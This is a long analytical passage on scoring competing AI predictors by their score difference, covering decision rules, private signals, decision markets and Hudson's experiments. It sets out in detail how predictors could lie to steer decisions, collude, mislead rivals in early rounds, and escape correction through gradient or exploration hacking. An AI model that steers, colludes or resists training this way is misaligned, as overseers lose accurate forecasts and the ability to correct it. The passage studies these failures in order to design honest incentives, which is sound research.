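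Suppose the user either likes a film or doesn't. Both models correctly give a probability of 0.8 that the user would like some other film, and the true probability for *Pulp Fiction* is 0.6. Under the optimistic rule, the stronger model can't make the other film's chance seem lower, because its rival reports it honestly. But it can report 0.81 for *Pulp Fiction*. Under the Brier score, this exaggeration lowers its expected score by 0.088, while the rival's report of zero lowers the rival's by 0.72, so the stronger model gains a net 0.632. The user watches the film they are less likely to enjoy, and both models' forecasts for it are wrong.

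At the extreme, a rival who knows nothing might report 0.5 for every action. Hudson notes that subtracting this rival's score does not change the lone predictor's incentive, just as subtracting the score of a fixed starting forecast of 0.5 did not. If the true chances are 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B and the decision maker averages the reports, the lone predictor's earlier lie of 0.2 for A works again. Under the optimistic rule, the rival's reports would put both A and B at 0.5, so the choice would depend on how the decision maker breaks ties.

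A better-informed predictor looks to the decision maker like an expert with a hidden interest in the decision. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) studies a single expert who privately knows both how likely the uncertain state is and how much it would gain from the action. The paper finds that the decision maker can still reward accuracy but cannot use the forecast to choose the action, which was the reason for asking for it. It therefore considers contracts in which the expert reports its stake as well as its belief, and the decision maker acts if the stake is above a cutoff that depends on the belief. In the example with A and B, the stake comes from the payment rule. B is worth 0.433 more to the informed predictor than A, and the decision maker can't calculate that number without knowing the true chances.

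### How large a gap the decision maker can tolerate

Two real predictors will never know exactly the same things, but under the optimistic rule, small differences in what they know cause only small problems. The argument for this is not Hudson's, and it covers the Brier score with two outcomes.

Suppose all of the rival's forecasts are within 0.02 of the true probabilities. The other predictor knows the true probabilities and what the rival will report, and it makes whatever reports maximize its expected score. Honest reports would give it an expected score of at least zero, so its best reports must do so too. Its forecast for the action taken therefore can't be further from the truth than the rival's, and neither report for that action can be more than 0.02 too high. The rival's report for the best action is at most 0.02 too low, and under the optimistic rule the informed predictor can't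 make that action look worse than the rival's report does. So the action taken is at most 0.04 less likely to succeed than the best one. The same limit, which an earlier section gave for two predictors who make honest mistakes, therefore also holds when one of them is free to lie.

Averaging the reports doesn't give the decision maker this protection. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.35. The rival correctly reports 0.6 for A but mistakenly reports 0.37 for B. The informed predictor falsely reports 0 for A and correctly reports 0.35 for B. The averages are 0.3 for A and 0.36 for B, so the decision maker chooses B. The informed predictor gains only 0.0008, but the decision maker's chance of success falls by 0.25. This strategy only works against a rival who reports what it believes, because a rival who foresaw the false zero for A could report a false zero for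 B and gain a lot. Under the optimistic rule, the rival's honest 0.6 for A would have led the decision maker to choose A.

So averaging is easier to commit to, but the optimistic rule is safer if the predictors may know slightly different things.

There are several ways to keep the gap small. Hudson and Treutlein hoped that two models trained together from the same starting point would stay about equal, because competition would close any small gap that opened. Hudson later added that when two models are about equally capable, neither can easily guess where the other is weaker, and each gains less from guessing correctly. He regards this as a stopgap and doesn't expect it to hold for sufficiently powerful models. The decision maker can also use two copies of one model, which know the same things by construction, though they may reason about each other in ways the theorem doesn't allow for.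 Another option is to make a different small random change to each copy's input, such as altering ten of a user's thousand film ratings, so that neither copy has a lasting advantage. But a small change in the input can sometimes cause a jump in the forecast, and a model that anticipated such jumps might distort its reports.

### Finding out who knows more

A decision maker who suspects that one predictor knows more than the other might try to tell from the record which one it is. That is hard when the record shows only the outcomes of the actions taken. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, studies this problem with a government that acts and an opposition that recommends alternatives. In each period, both choose among several options, and an outside observer sees both choices but only the outcome of the government's. One side knows everything the other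 knows and more. The observer scores each period and picks a winner by the average score. Each side cares only about being picked, so the two are in a zero-sum contest, like Hudson's predictors.

Some test of this kind identifies the better-informed side if both sides choose at the same time, but no such test works in general if one side chooses after seeing the other's choice. Even when the sides choose simultaneously, the test can lead the government far from the best choice, because the government chooses in order to win the test. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed side and secure more than half of the welfare that the best decisions would bring, and tossing a coin between the two options already secures half.

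Unlike in Hudson's setting, the contestants name options instead of reporting probabilities, and one of them makes the decision, so the theorem doesn't directly limit the score difference. But a contrast Babichenko draws still applies. In the ordinary problem of comparing two forecasters, the forecasts don't affect what anyone observes, and tests can identify the better forecaster and usually also encourage accurate forecasts. When the contestants' reports determine which outcomes anyone sees, however, a contest that reveals who knows more can reward bad decisions.

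### Predictors with private signals

In the cases so far, one predictor knows more than the other. Two consultants are more likely to each know something the other doesn't, which causes a further problem even if they are equally well informed.

Suppose each predictor privately sees a signal that is 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the other's. A succeeds with probability (1 + the sum of the two signals)/4. B succeeds with probability 0.51, and both predictors know this. A predictor who sees 0 believes that A succeeds with probability 0.375, the average of 0.25 and 0.5, and one who sees 1 believes that the probability is 0.625. The table shows what happens under the optimistic rule if both report what they believe.

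| First signal | Second signal | Reports for A | True chance for A | Action taken | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.25 | B | B |
| 0 | 1 | 0.375 and 0.625 | 0.50 | A | B |
| 1 | 0 | 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.50 | A | B |
| 1 | 1 | 0.625 and 0.625 | 0.75 | A | A |

If the signals differ, the decision maker takes the wrong action even though both predictors are honest. The loss is only 0.01 here because B is barely better. If B's chance were 0.62, honest reports would still lead the decision maker to A, and the loss would be 0.12.

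It is not best for both predictors to be honest either. Suppose one predictor sees 0 and its rival reports honestly. If the rival also saw 0, the decision maker takes B and never scores the forecasts for A. The decision maker takes A only if the rival saw 1, and then A's true chance is 0.5. So the predictor should report 0.5 for A, not the 0.375 it believes. Under the Brier score, it then scores 0.031 whenever the decision maker takes A, or 0.016 on average, whereas an honest report would score 0. Hudson identifies this as a major obstacle: a predictor does best by reporting what will happen given that the decision maker chooses the action, and that choice is evidence about what the other predictors reported.

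Under the Brier score, there is an equilibrium in which a predictor who sees 0 reports 0.5 for A, one who sees 1 reports 0.625, and both report 0.51 for B. The decision maker still takes A when the signals differ. A predictor who sees 1 reports its true beliefs about both actions but expects to lose 0.016. With shared knowledge, an honest predictor never expects to lose, whatever the rival does. Private signals remove that guarantee because the rival's report can contain information the honest predictor doesn't have.

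Economists who study decision markets know a closely related problem. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Robin Hanson calls it decision selection bias and traces it to new information that may come out after traders set prices for each possible decision, and that may then influence the decision. His example in *Decision Selection Bias* is a company deciding whether to dump its chief executive. The company wants to know how dumping the executive would affect its share price, but the market estimates the price in the cases where the company does it. The two can differ if the company acts on information that the traders lacked.

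*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* compares this to studies of vitamin D. People with high levels of the vitamin die less often, but largely because they tend to be richer, thinner and healthier, and randomised trials suggest that taking it helps only a little. In the example with signals, choosing A is like having a high vitamin level. The choice tends to accompany a good signal, so A does better when chosen than a predictor who sees 0 would otherwise expect. Hanson's three steps can occur even with a single forecaster, if the decision maker learns something after the forecast. With two predictors who each hold private information, this condition is always met, because after each forecast the decision maker also learns what the other predictor said.

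Honesty isn't an equilibrium either when the decision maker averages the two forecasts, which seems the natural way to combine two pieces of information. If both predictors honestly report their beliefs, the average for A is 0.375, 0.5 or 0.625, and comparing it with 0.51 gives the right decision every time. But a predictor who sees 0 can report 0.5 instead of 0.375. If the rival saw 1, the average becomes 0.5625, and the decision maker again takes A when B is better. The predictor's forecast is then exactly right and the rival's isn't, so the predictor earns 0.016 on average.

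The average is also the wrong probability in two of the three cases. When both predictors report 0.625, the true chance is 0.75, because two good signals are stronger evidence than one. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) examines how a decision maker can use such patterns. A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which it gives probability p happen about a fraction p of the time, as is true of both honest predictors in this example. The paper points out that two calibrated forecasts can jointly reveal much more than either does alone, and its benchmark doesn't require the decision maker to know what signals the forecasters received. But it assumes that the forecasts are calibrated. If the decision maker here took A only when both predictors reported 0.625, a predictor who saw 1 would know that its forecast for A counts only when the true chance is 0.75, and would want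 to report a higher number.

The full lottery mentioned earlier, which gives every action some chance, however bad the action, and divides the ordinary score by that chance, works even when predictors have private signals. If an action is twice as likely under one signal, its score is divided by twice as much, so the choice of action no longer distorts the forecast, and a predictor who sees 0 does best to report 0.375. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), which is about paying for advice in ordinary language, lists randomised decisions like this and Hudson's zero-sum scores as interchangeable ways to handle advice that determines which outcome anyone observes. They are interchangeable only if the predictors have the same information, which the zero-sum scores require and the full lottery does not.

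Hudson spent a significant part of his project looking for a payment and decision rule that would make predictors honest about private information, and came to doubt that one exists.

### Forecasting in rounds

The predictors could try to solve the problem of private information by sharing it before the decision. Hudson conjectures that this can work when they start from the same beliefs and then receive private signals. He suggests that some combination of payment and decision rule would lead predictors who repeatedly make public forecasts to converge on the belief they would hold if they pooled everything they knew. He models this on Aumann's agreement theorem, under which people who start from the same beliefs cannot continue to disagree if their current opinions are common knowledge between them.

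In the example, two rounds would be enough for honest predictors. A first report of 0.375 or 0.625 reveals which signal the predictor saw. By the second round, both predictors know the same things, as the theorem requires, and both report A's true chance.

A predictor can lie in the first round to mislead its rival in the second. Suppose the decision maker chooses by applying the optimistic rule to the second-round forecasts, and adds up the Brier scores from both rounds. A predictor that saw 1 reports 0.375 in the first round, as if it had seen 0, and the rival believes it.

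If the rival saw 0, it now thinks that both predictors saw 0 and reports 0.25 for A, whose true chance is 0.5. The liar reports 0.52, so the decision maker takes A, and the liar gains 0.124. Both predictors reported 0.375 in the first round, so the lie doesn't lower the liar's score in that round.

If the rival saw 1, A's true chance of success is 0.75, and the liar's first forecast would score badly if the decision maker took A. But the misled rival reports only 0.5 for A in the second round. The liar reports 0.5 too, and the decision maker takes B, so nobody scores the first lie. Both predictors score zero, while the decision maker gets a 0.51 chance of success instead of 0.75.

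On average, the liar earns 0.062 against a trusting rival. A less trusting rival would discount the first forecast, but then honest first forecasts would also convey less. Proving the conjecture would require showing that the predictors still end up pooling their information when each allows for the other's lies. Hudson notes that a comparable result about how markets combine information was the basis of a major economics paper, and he left the problem for later.

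*Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) suggests that publishing less may help. In its model, two experts each receive two private signals about a true-or-false question and give a report after each signal. Between the reports, a platform may show one expert's first report to the other. The paper considers a platform that sometimes tells the experts when they agree but never tells them when they disagree. If it always announced agreement, silence would reveal disagreement. Under certain conditions, both experts then want to report their first signals truthfully, even if an expert who lies at first can make the best possible use of the later feedback.

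This is the kind of early lie that worries Hudson. His other problem, that a forecast goes unchecked when the decision maker chooses something else, doesn't arise in this model because everyone learns the truth after the decision maker acts. If the experts care only about their reputations, the model also has another equilibrium in which both ignore their information.

In the 2025 version of his paper, Hudson proposes a different approach, studying how predictors' regret changes as they learn each other's information. Regret here means how much a predictor could have gained, in hindsight, by consistently replacing one kind of report with another.

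### The experiments

Hudson's experiments test whether models trained on the score difference stop steering. They use an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A neural network with random weights maps the context and an action to the true distribution of outcomes. The decision maker is a program with randomly generated preferences. It evaluates each action by the more favourable of the two forecasts, then chooses by softmax, so every action has some chance of being chosen.

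The models learn to predict outcomes under the logarithmic score. Training would ordinarily treat the action as given, but Hudson lets the training procedure account for how each forecast changes the decision maker's choice. This directly rewards the model for steering that choice, and is the simplest way to create such an incentive.

The model's expected score is the sum over actions of D(a) × s(a), where D(a) is the chance that the decision maker takes action a and s(a) is the model's expected score on it. Training can raise this sum by making forecasts more accurate, which raises s(a), or by steering, which moves D towards actions where s(a) is already high. If the model is instead trained on the difference between its score and that of an identical copy, whose forecasts count as constants, each term of the sum becomes D(a) × [s(a) − s′(a)], where s′(a) is the copy's score. The bracket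 is zero for every action, so changing D does not raise the sum, but raising s(a) helps as much as before.

The first experiment compares three ways of training a model from scratch. The baseline uses the ordinary score. The second method uses the identical copy. The third uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Running the same model twice with different parts switched off produces two slightly different forecasts, and each trains against the other. Hudson applies dropout to all the models, so dropout itself can't explain the differences between them.

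Under both versions of the score difference, the models became more accurate about the actions taken and about all eight actions weighted equally. The two versions performed very similarly. Accuracy was slightly higher for the actions taken because the decision maker's preferred actions tended to have more predictable outcomes. The baseline model made the largest gains in accuracy on the actions taken. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, at which point the decision maker's utility stopped improving. Under the score difference, utility kept rising and ended higher. Both versions' differences from the baseline were statistically significant.

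Hudson explains the baseline's decline as a vicious circle. The worse the model's forecast for some action, the more the model gains by steering the decision maker away from that action. Improving the forecast could make the decision maker more likely to take the action, which would lower the model's score, so training discourages the improvement. A researcher who looked only at accuracy on the actions taken would have preferred the baseline model, even though it served the decision maker worst.

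The second experiment tests whether further training can undo steering in a model that has already learned it. It again uses the identical copy and the dropout version, and compares them with a baseline that removes the incentive to steer by ignoring how forecasts affect the choice of action, much like training on historical data alone. The identical copy performed about the same as the baseline, as expected from the formula, since the steering term is zero in both. The dropout version reduced steering faster, reached higher accuracy and gave the decision maker higher utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over the baseline but not over the identical copy.

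Hudson gives two tentative explanations for the dropout version's advantage. In the December 2024 version, he suggests that dropout led the decision maker to take a wider range of actions. In the 2025 version, he suggests that slight differences between the forecasts help training progress when it has stalled. Suppose the model has learned to misreport some action so that the decision maker rarely takes it. If one of the two forecasts for that action is better, the bracket s(a) − s′(a) is positive, and the side with the better forecast gains by making the action more likely. The decision maker then takes the action more often, which gives the model more feedback about it.

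This is the same incentive that led the informed predictor to steer towards B when its rival overrated B. It helps in the experiment because dropout decides at random which side is ahead on which action, so over many rounds neither side gains from steering in any particular direction. A predictor that really knew more would be ahead on the same actions every time and would keep steering towards them.

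Hudson says that the dropout version provides evidence about predictors with different information, and that it did not lead to dishonesty. It does provide evidence about random disagreement, but both forecasts come from the same weights and the same eight context variables, so neither predictor has knowledge the other lacks or can predict the other's errors. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the film example or the private signals. One could test those cases by training two separate models and hiding some of the context variables from one of them. Hudson and Treutlein listed experiments with unequally capable models among their next steps in 2023, but the published experiments don't include one.

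Besides making the two changes to the decision rule mentioned earlier, Hudson checked whether the results held when he replaced the logarithmic score with the Brier score, used more than two predictors, or trained the models on historical data first. None of these changes made a major difference. The check with more predictors still drew all of them from one model, so it varied the number of rivals but not how much each one knew.

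## Assumptions about the predictors' aims and their influence on the outcome

Two predictors who know the same things can still agree to lie if both want the decision maker to take the worse action. Suppose again that action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25, and that both predictors sell equipment that only B requires. Both report 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, so the decision maker takes B. Each predictor scores zero, as it would have if both had told the truth, but each also sells its equipment.

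The theorem assumes that each predictor wants only to maximise its own expected score. Such predictors would have no reason to make this agreement. Their scores add up to zero whatever they report, so no agreement can raise both, and either predictor could gain 0.223 under the logarithmic score by breaking the agreement and telling the truth about A. An interest in B gives the predictors a reason to agree, and it can outweigh the reward for breaking the agreement.

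### What it costs to buy a decision

Hudson doesn't calculate how strong such an interest has to be, but it can be worked out for the Brier score and the optimistic rule. In the shared lie that is least tempting to break, both predictors report just below 0.25 for A. A predictor that broke the agreement by reporting 0.5 for A would gain 0.125, so neither breaks it if B is worth more than that to each of them. For two actions whose chances differ by d, the threshold is 2d², which is 0.0002 when the chances differ by 0.01.

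A predictor with an interest in B can get B chosen without the other predictor's help. If it reports slightly more than 0.5 for B, the optimistic rule leads the decision maker to take B. The exaggeration lowers the predictor's score by 0.125 and raises its honest rival's by the same amount. Scoring by the difference therefore penalizes steering, but a predictor whose outside interest outweighs the penalty will still exaggerate.

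The decision maker can raise the price of buying B by multiplying all the payments. This didn't help with a lone predictor, because the gain from lying grew in proportion. But a profit from selling equipment doesn't grow with the payments, so multiplying them by 100 raises the price from 0.125 to 12.5.

Higher payments help much less when the decision maker puts a huge value on a rare outcome. In the earlier example with a windfall worth 1,000, a predictor could lie to make B look best and lose only about 0.0000001 under the Brier score. Even if the decision maker multiplied the payments by a million, the loss would be only about 0.1. Under the logarithmic score, the smallest loss from such a lie is about 0.00025, so that score is far safer against predictors with outside interests.

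Hiring a third predictor with no interest in B defeats some agreements. If two predictors report 0.2 for A and the third is honest, the decision maker takes A, and the two liars lose 0.112 each under the logarithmic score. But they could still get B by both exaggerating their forecasts for it. Under the Brier score, each would then lose only 0.0625, half of what one predictor would lose by doing this alone.

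### Whether training would prevent collusion

Hudson and Treutlein themselves raised the danger of collusion in 2023. Two models trained on the score difference might learn some other goal instead, compromise and cooperate. Hudson and Treutlein thought this unlikely, because a model would have to give up score now for a later benefit. The score difference doesn't reward a model for changing the situations it will face later, so they expected training to give models little reason to plan that far ahead.

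A commenter on the post argued that training would stop collusion. If going along with a lie lowers a model's score, training adjusts the model towards reports that score higher. The models could then collude only rarely, or in a short burst that training soon corrects. To keep colluding, a model would have to interfere with its own training. It might behave so that training doesn't change its goals, which researchers call gradient hacking. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the rewards for what it tries, it might avoid trying the honest report, which is called exploration hacking.

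This argument works only if training can find the higher-scoring honest report, which it may not do when the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. Gradient descent responds to the effects of small changes, and raising the forecast for A from 0.2 to 0.21 has no effect because the decision maker still takes B. The predictor gains 0.223 only if its forecast jumps past 0.25. Two models could therefore get stuck on the same dishonest forecast for A without either of them scheming.

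Training can correct both forecasts for A only if the decision maker takes A often enough, as with the lottery described earlier. Nothing corrects models that begin to collude after training ends.

### Copies that expect each other to agree

Using two copies of one model ensures that both predictors know the same things, but each copy may expect the other's report to match its own, even if it lies. If so, it expects a score of zero whatever it reports and has no incentive to be honest.

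The theorem assumes that each predictor treats its rival's report as fixed. A predictor does this if it follows causal decision theory, meaning that it judges an act by what the act would cause. Suppose such a predictor faces a copy of itself and expects the copy to report 0.2 for A. Its own report can't change the copy's, so it expects to score 0.223 by reporting 0.5. A predictor that followed evidential decision theory would instead treat its own report of 0.5 as evidence that the copy is reporting 0.5 too, so it would expect to score zero. In his longer account of the work, Hudson writes that how to make a model follow causal decision theory, and keep following it, is an open problem.

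A partial link weakens the incentive to be honest. Suppose a copy thinks its twin will match its report with probability r and will otherwise report what the copy expected. Matching reports score zero, so the link multiplies every expected gain or loss by 1 − r, which shrinks the incentive but doesn't remove or reverse it for any r below 1. With r at 0.9, the expected gain from telling the truth about A falls from 0.223 to 0.022.

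Even a slight interest in B can outweigh such a small reward. A copy that exaggerates B to just above 0.5 loses 0.125 under the Brier score if its twin doesn't match the exaggeration, and nothing if it does. With r at 0.99, the expected loss falls to 0.00125.

Hudson's experiments build the causal assumption into training by treating the identical copy's forecasts as constants. If training instead adjusted both forecasts together, the two scores would always change by the same amount, so their difference would stay at zero and the model would learn nothing. Treating the copy's forecasts as constants determines what training rewards, but not how a more capable model would reason about its copies after training.

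### Loosely described actions

Conditional forecasts were supposed to stop a forecast from affecting its own outcome, but they do so only if the description of the action leaves nothing important open. In Hudson and Treutlein's example, someone asks how much they will enjoy lunch if they have pizza and if they have a burger. "Pizza" leaves the restaurant open, so a predictor might use its forecast to push the diner towards a chain whose meals are easy to predict because they are all alike. In Hudson's later version, the diner chooses a restaurant without deciding what to order, so a forecast that they won't enjoy the meal may lead them to order something cheap.

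Scoring predictors by the difference between their scores removes their incentive to favour the predictable chain, because predictable meals raise both scores equally. But if forecasts can affect the outcome directly, each predictor gains by moving the outcome towards its own forecast and away from its rival's.

Suppose the diner has settled on pizza and reads one of the two forecasts, picked at random, before choosing a restaurant. A forecast of 0.6 leads them to one where they have a 0.6 chance of enjoying the meal, so the forecast is accurate. A forecast of 0.7 makes them more ambitious, and they choose one where the chance is 0.8. If both predictors report 0.6, both are right and neither gains. If one reports 0.7 instead, the diner reads that forecast half the time. The chance is then 0.8, and the predictor gains 0.06 under the Brier score because its forecast is closer than its rival's.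 The other half of the time, the chance is 0.6 and the predictor loses 0.02. Its average gain is 0.02, so the accurate pair of forecasts isn't an equilibrium.

Hudson studied forecasts with no stated action in results that he cut from the paper for space. If the decision maker reveals a randomly picked forecast, as the diner does, almost any forecast that would prove accurate when revealed can fail to be an equilibrium, depending on the response to forecasts. Alternatively, the decision maker can name one predictor in advance and reveal its forecast to the others before they report. All the predictors then agree on a forecast that proves accurate when revealed, if there is one. If there are several, the predictors have no preference among them and might settle on one that sends the diner to a bad restaurant when another would have sent the diner to a good one.

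### Searching a long list of actions

Describing actions in more detail leaves less room for influence, but it can produce too many actions to forecast one by one. Hudson proves that the decision maker can still find the best of n actions with about log n comparisons, which is ten for a thousand actions and twenty for a million. It splits the list in half and asks what will happen if it commits to each half and then continues in the same way. It picks the better half and repeats the process until one action is left.

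Suppose the chances that the diner will enjoy four meals are as follows.

| Meal | Chance of enjoying it |
|---|---|
| Margherita pizza | 0.5 |
| Pepperoni pizza | 0.7 |
| Cheeseburger | 0.6 |
| Veggie burger | 0.2 |

The diner first asks about pizzas and burgers. The diner would order the pepperoni after choosing pizza and the cheeseburger after choosing burgers, so the true forecasts are 0.7 for pizza and 0.6 for burgers. The diner chooses pizza, compares the two pizzas and orders the pepperoni.

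The proof is by induction on the length of the list. If there are two meals, the ordinary theorem applies. Suppose the procedure finds the best meal on every list shorter than n. A list of n meals splits into two shorter lists, so whichever half the diner chooses, they get the best meal in it. The true forecast for a half is therefore the forecast for its best meal. Choosing between the halves amounts to choosing between two meals, and by the ordinary theorem the diner chooses the better one.

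It doesn't matter how the diner splits the list. A veggie burger in the same half as the pepperoni pizza wouldn't make that half look worse, because the diner would never choose the burger. The split can matter if the diner picks at random but favors better-looking options, because a bad meal in either half might then be the one they eat.

The search also requires that the predictors be rewarded only by the difference in their scores, with no extra fee for each comparison. Suppose the diner has three meals to choose from and first compares one meal with the other two as a pair. Choosing the pair leads to another comparison, so if each comparison earned the predictors a fee, they would prefer the pair even if the single meal were the best. One fee for the whole search wouldn't have this effect.

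Hudson also gives a shortcut that needs only one comparison. The decision maker asks one predictor which action the decision maker will take, and gives it an ordinary score for being right. The decision maker then compares that action with the set of all the others. If the predictor names the pepperoni pizza, the diner compares its 0.7 with the 0.6 they would get by searching the rest of the menu, and orders it. If the predictor names the margherita, the rest of the menu looks better, so the diner chooses something else and the prediction is wrong. The predictor therefore does best by naming the best meal.

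Both methods rely on the predictors to do most of the work of finding the best action. To predict what will happen if the diner chooses pizza, a predictor has to know which pizza the diner will eventually pick. With a million actions, it has to know the best of half a million. A mistake in the first round can permanently rule out the best action.

No amount of detail helps if the forecast affects the outcome after the choice is made. A diner who has read that the pepperoni pizza will disappoint may enjoy it less for that reason. A program could avoid this by reading the forecasts and placing the order without showing them to the diner.

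### Predictors and forecasts that change the world

Published forecasts can affect far more people than the decision maker. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that people treat the probabilities on prediction markets as common knowledge and use them to coordinate, so the probabilities can help shape the behaviour that determines the outcome. It also argues that people start doing this before the markets have proved accurate. The same problem would arise under Hudson's scheme, though the paper isn't about that scheme. If a government published forecasts of bank failures under two policies, a bad forecast for the chosen policy might start a run on the banks. Keeping the forecasts secret would prevent this, but the government may need to publish them to justify its choice.

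A predictor might also act on the world. A reader of Hudson's longer account asked whether competing predictors would try to make the world harder to understand, since each benefits when the other does badly. Hudson replied that they would gain nothing from this, because a less predictable world lowers every predictor's score equally, so the changes cancel.

The reader then described a case in which they don't cancel. Everyone expects Bob to win the presidency, but one predictor bribes him to drop out and forecasts that Alice is certain to win. If the rival gives Bob a 0.9 chance, the briber gains 1.62 under the Brier score. A lone predictor on the ordinary Brier score could gain only 0.18 from the bribe, because it expects −0.18 for an honest forecast of 0.9 and would score zero once Alice was certain to win. In this case, the gain from the bribe is nine times as large with competition.

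Hudson agreed that predictors able to influence the world in other ways would have this incentive, but replied that a predictive model can by default only make predictions. That is a reason to use a model that only outputs probabilities, but a human consultant, or a model that can also send messages and spend money, would still have the incentive.

### When the decision maker knows something else

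The theorem also assumes that the decision maker chooses using only the predictors' reports. If the decision maker also uses information that the predictors lack, an accurate forecast can misrepresent an action's effect because of the decision selection bias described earlier.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are frail, and the doctors can see which ones but the predictors can't. Extra care cuts a frail patient's risk of death from 60% to 30%, and a robust patient's from 10% to 5%. The doctors give extra care only to the frail. The accurate forecasts are a 30% risk with extra care and a 10% risk without it, so extra care appears to triple the risk when it halves it. A manager who took this difference to be the effect of extra care, and so ended it, would raise the average risk from 20% to 35%.

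People who design decision markets have long known about this bias. In the 2002 slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson considers questions such as how moving troops would affect the chance of war, and lists the bias among the potential problems. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, gives an example in which the bias leads a society governed by such markets to make the wrong choice in a presidential election.

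The argument became livelier in 2025, when *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* presented an example with two coins. Futarchy is Hanson's proposal to govern by such markets. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. People trade contracts on each coin that pay a dollar if it lands heads. The coin with the higher price is flipped, and traders in the other coin get their money back. A trader should pay more for coin B, even though it is slightly less likely to land heads, because if someone discovers that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. When Bolton Bailey ran a real market of this kind, with the truth about coin B revealed a day before the close, traders bid its price far above coin A's.

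In that experiment the prices were right by the time the market closed, because by then everyone knew the truth about coin B. To keep them wrong until the end, the post proposed a version with a random closing time. On any day, the market is as likely to close as the truth about coin B is to come out, and usually neither happens. If coin B stays ahead until one of them does, bets on it stand unless the truth comes out first and is bad, which has a chance of 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.205. Its contract is therefore worth 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents. If the market closes before the truth comes out, coin B is flipped, although coin A was the better choice.

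Hudson's predictors would make the same forecast. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.65, while B has a 0.59 probability of being certain to succeed and is otherwise certain to fail. After reading the reports, the decision maker has a one-half chance of learning whether B will succeed before it chooses. If it learns nothing, it follows the optimistic rule. Both predictors report 0.65 for A and 0.742 for B, and neither can gain by changing its report under the Brier score. B succeeds in 74.2% of the cases where the decision maker takes it, so the forecast is accurate. But when the decision maker has learned nothing, it takes B and has a 59% chance of success, when A would have given it 65%.

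*Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson's reply, accepts that the prices in both coin markets are badly biased and recommends avoiding arrangements where information arrives between the forecast and the decision. People who know what the decision maker knows should be allowed to trade, and the decision maker should announce when it is about to decide. If it isn't sure when it will decide, it can treat waiting as one of the options and run a new market each time.

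The same remedy works for the predictors. The decision maker can ask about taking A now, taking B now, and waiting to see whether it learns more. The true forecasts are 0.65, 0.59 and 0.753, so it waits. If it learns something, it tells the predictors and asks for new forecasts. Otherwise, it asks again and takes A. Waiting is like one half of the list in the search described above, because it stands for the best choice the decision maker can make later.

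A later critic argues that decision markets stay biased even if the market makes the decision and nobody else has any information. In the critic's example, a market decides whether to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars. The statue would do slight harm, but traders expect the market to approve it only if the economy is strong. Contracts that pay out if the statue is approved are therefore worth more, and the market approves it. The market could also reject a useful bailout, because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming.

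The bronze bull problem depends on traders knowing different things about the economy. If Hudson's two predictors share all their knowledge and the decision depends only on their reports, neither learns anything new from the statue's approval, so their forecasts with and without the statue differ only by the statue's effect. Predictors with private signals would face the same problem even if the decision maker had no information of its own.

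Another remedy is to make some decisions at random. Hanson once proposed rolling two dice and, if both showed one, flipping a coin to decide whether to change a policy. Traders would then bet on what would happen in those cases. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he suggests the less wasteful method of randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes the market would otherwise have approved. This gives good estimates of what happens without a change, but the estimates for adopted changes can still be biased.

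The critic replies that if bets count only when a coin flip decides, manipulating the price becomes very cheap. Suppose that happens 1% of the time, and officials otherwise give a contract to the firm with the higher price about 80% of the time. A firm could then risk up to roughly 160 times the value of the contract on pushing up its own price and still break even. Similarly, a predictor with an interest in B would lose 0.125 for exaggerating B only when the coin flip chose B, or about 0.0006 on average. The decision maker could restore the full average penalty by scaling up the payments, but it would then have to make very large payments on rare occasions.

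### When the recorded outcome is wrong

The decision maker can score a forecast only against the outcome it records, so the predictors forecast what it will record. If the record is wrong, their honest forecasts will not match what actually happened, and neither predictor can gain by correcting the error.

Purely random errors do little harm. If the hospital misrecords one outcome in ten, whatever the treatment, a true success rate of 50% still appears as 50%, and a true rate of 25% appears as 30%. The better treatment still looks better, and a hospital that knows its error rate can work out the true figures.

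Errors that differ between actions can change the choice. Suppose treatment A succeeds half the time and treatment B 40% of the time. The hospital records every result of A, but half the patients for whom B fails go elsewhere and are never recorded. B then succeeds in 57% of recorded cases, so both predictors report 0.5 for A and 0.57 for B, and the hospital chooses B. A predictor who reported the true 0.4 for B would lose 0.059 under the Brier score whenever the hospital recorded the result.

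*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) considers prediction markets that settle bets on outcomes that can't be verified. It concludes that these markets can be truthful only if the traders have a common prior, meaning that they held the same beliefs before any of them received private information.

Hudson's predictors would meet this condition, but it isn't enough to replace the missing outcome. If the decision maker scored each predictor against the other's report, two identical lies would score as well as two identical honest reports. Neither predictor would be rewarded for abandoning a shared lie, because its honest report would disagree with its rival's and no outcome would show that it was right.

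## Whether other payment schemes can do as much

Hudson also claims that any symmetric payment that leads the decision maker to the best action in every equilibrium must be the score difference, possibly plus a term that the predictor can't influence. He has published three versions of this uniqueness theorem, which set different conditions on the payment.

| Version | What the payment must achieve | Form it must then have |
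|---|---|---|
| Hudson's longer account of the work | The best action and honest forecasts for it in every equilibrium, and a strict reward for honesty about any action taken | The score difference |
| December 2024 version | The best action and honest forecasts for it in every equilibrium | The score difference plus a constant |
| 2025 version | The best action in every equilibrium, whatever the decision maker's preferences, and a strict reward for honesty about any action taken | The score difference plus a term that depends only on the other predictors' reports |

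The strict reward matters because the decision maker can change what it pays for reports that never occur in equilibrium. Hudson points out in the longer account that such changes need not harm the equilibria.

Suppose the decision maker doubles the score difference whenever the two forecasts for the action taken are more than 0.5 apart. The proof of the main theorem depends only on whether a predictor's expected payment is positive, zero or negative, which doubling doesn't change. In every equilibrium, the decision maker still takes the best action and both forecasts for it are true. Yet this payment isn't the score difference plus a constant, so the theorem in the December 2024 version is false as stated.

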